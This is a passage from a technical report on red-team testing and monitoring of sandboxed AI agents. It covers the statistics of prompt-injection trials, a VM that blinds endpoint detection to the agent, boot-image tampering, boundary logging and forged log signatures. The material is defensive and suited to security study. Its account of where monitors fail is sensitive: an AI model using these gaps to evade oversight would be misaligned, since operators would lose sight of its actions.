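Variations on one attack aren't independent trials, because a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each attack and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 300 attacks in ten versions each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as only about 1,600 independent ones. This raises the upper limit to about 0.19%, although Kaur treats the correction as an approximation.

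A tester who adjusts each attempt in response to the last has run a single trial, even after a hundred attempts. Such a trial can be worth much more than one fixed prompt if the tester is good at finding real weaknesses. To measure the tester's skill, the operator can first give them a copy of the system with a known weakness and see how often they find it.

Hand-picked probes can't establish an upper limit on the failure rate, because an attacker looks for cases the tester missed. Even if Kenney and colleagues had drawn their 16 probes at random, a clean result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%. They chose the probes deliberately, and they say that no confidence interval would be meaningful. Their results are still useful evidence about the 16 cases they tested.

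A random sample represents only the collection of attacks it came from. Kaur shows that a test with no failures on one collection does not bound the failure rate in real use unless some assumption connects the two. For example, an operator who runs 3,000 published injections without a failure has learned little about a new kind of injection.

It therefore helps to record the kinds of failure as well as the number. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when a system is safe to release, based on the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. A failure can count as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. If new kinds keep appearing, the operator should keep testing, even if the failure rate is low.

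A test can also miss real failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. The deliberate leak partly checks how thorough a credential test is, because a test that misses a known leak can't be trusted to find an unknown one.

### Monitoring lost through isolation

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors their computers for suspicious programs, file changes and network connections. Anthropic found that the virtual machine used to confine the agent in Claude Cowork also prevented this software from inspecting the processes inside. The whole virtual machine appears on the host as a single program, so a malicious package could search for credentials there without triggering an alert.

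Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that Cowork's activity is missing from Anthropic's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports. The remaining built-in option uses OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending logs to monitoring systems, and leaves out prompts and tool names by default. Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, which sells monitoring software, built a system to collect these logs from Claude Code and Cowork.

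Software on the host can still protect the files the virtual machine boots from. Elastic's detection rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* raises an alert when those files change unexpectedly. An attacker who replaced them could run code in later sessions, which endpoint software doesn't normally monitor.

The repository agent's operator could install monitoring software inside the microVM, but an attacker with administrator rights there could turn it off. Logs made at the boundary are more reliable, because code in the sandbox can't edit them. GitHub keeps such logs at the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway. For the repository agent, the operator could record the following:

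| Where | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | Time, job, destination, amount of data, and whether the proxy allowed the request | Attempts to reach unapproved addresses or the metadata service |
| Broker | The credential's name, the destination, the operation and the decision | Unusual requests, or a placeholder in the wrong place |
| Model proxy | Number, size and cost of requests | Work done for an attacker |
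| Tool gateway | Tool names, arguments and results, with secrets removed | The text that led to a harmful call |
| Change queue | Each proposed change, the checks it passed and who approved it | How a hostile change got through |
| Host | When each microVM started and stopped, and a fingerprint of its image | Altered images and unexpected machines |

Tracekit Box records each time its broker blocks a program from sending a placeholder to the wrong place. An ordinary program has little reason to do this, so each record is a particularly useful warning, and the operator should investigate it.

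The logs must not become another place where attackers can steal credentials. Kenney and colleagues advise removing login headers, cookies and signed links from the logs, but keeping the connector's name, the broker's decision and an identifier that links related entries.

Tracekit Box's boundary logs record commands sent into the microVM and requests that leave it, but not the processes those commands start. The operator may therefore learn that a package tried to contact an unknown site, but not which files it had read first.

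Attackers may also try to change the logs. Tracekit Box signs its records so that changes are detectable, and it stops the job if it can't save an important one. In Ghosh's tests, however, the signing program ran under the same user account as the program that manages the sandboxes, so another program under that account could have signed false records. The operator should send the logs to a separate machine and give the agent's host permission only to add entries.
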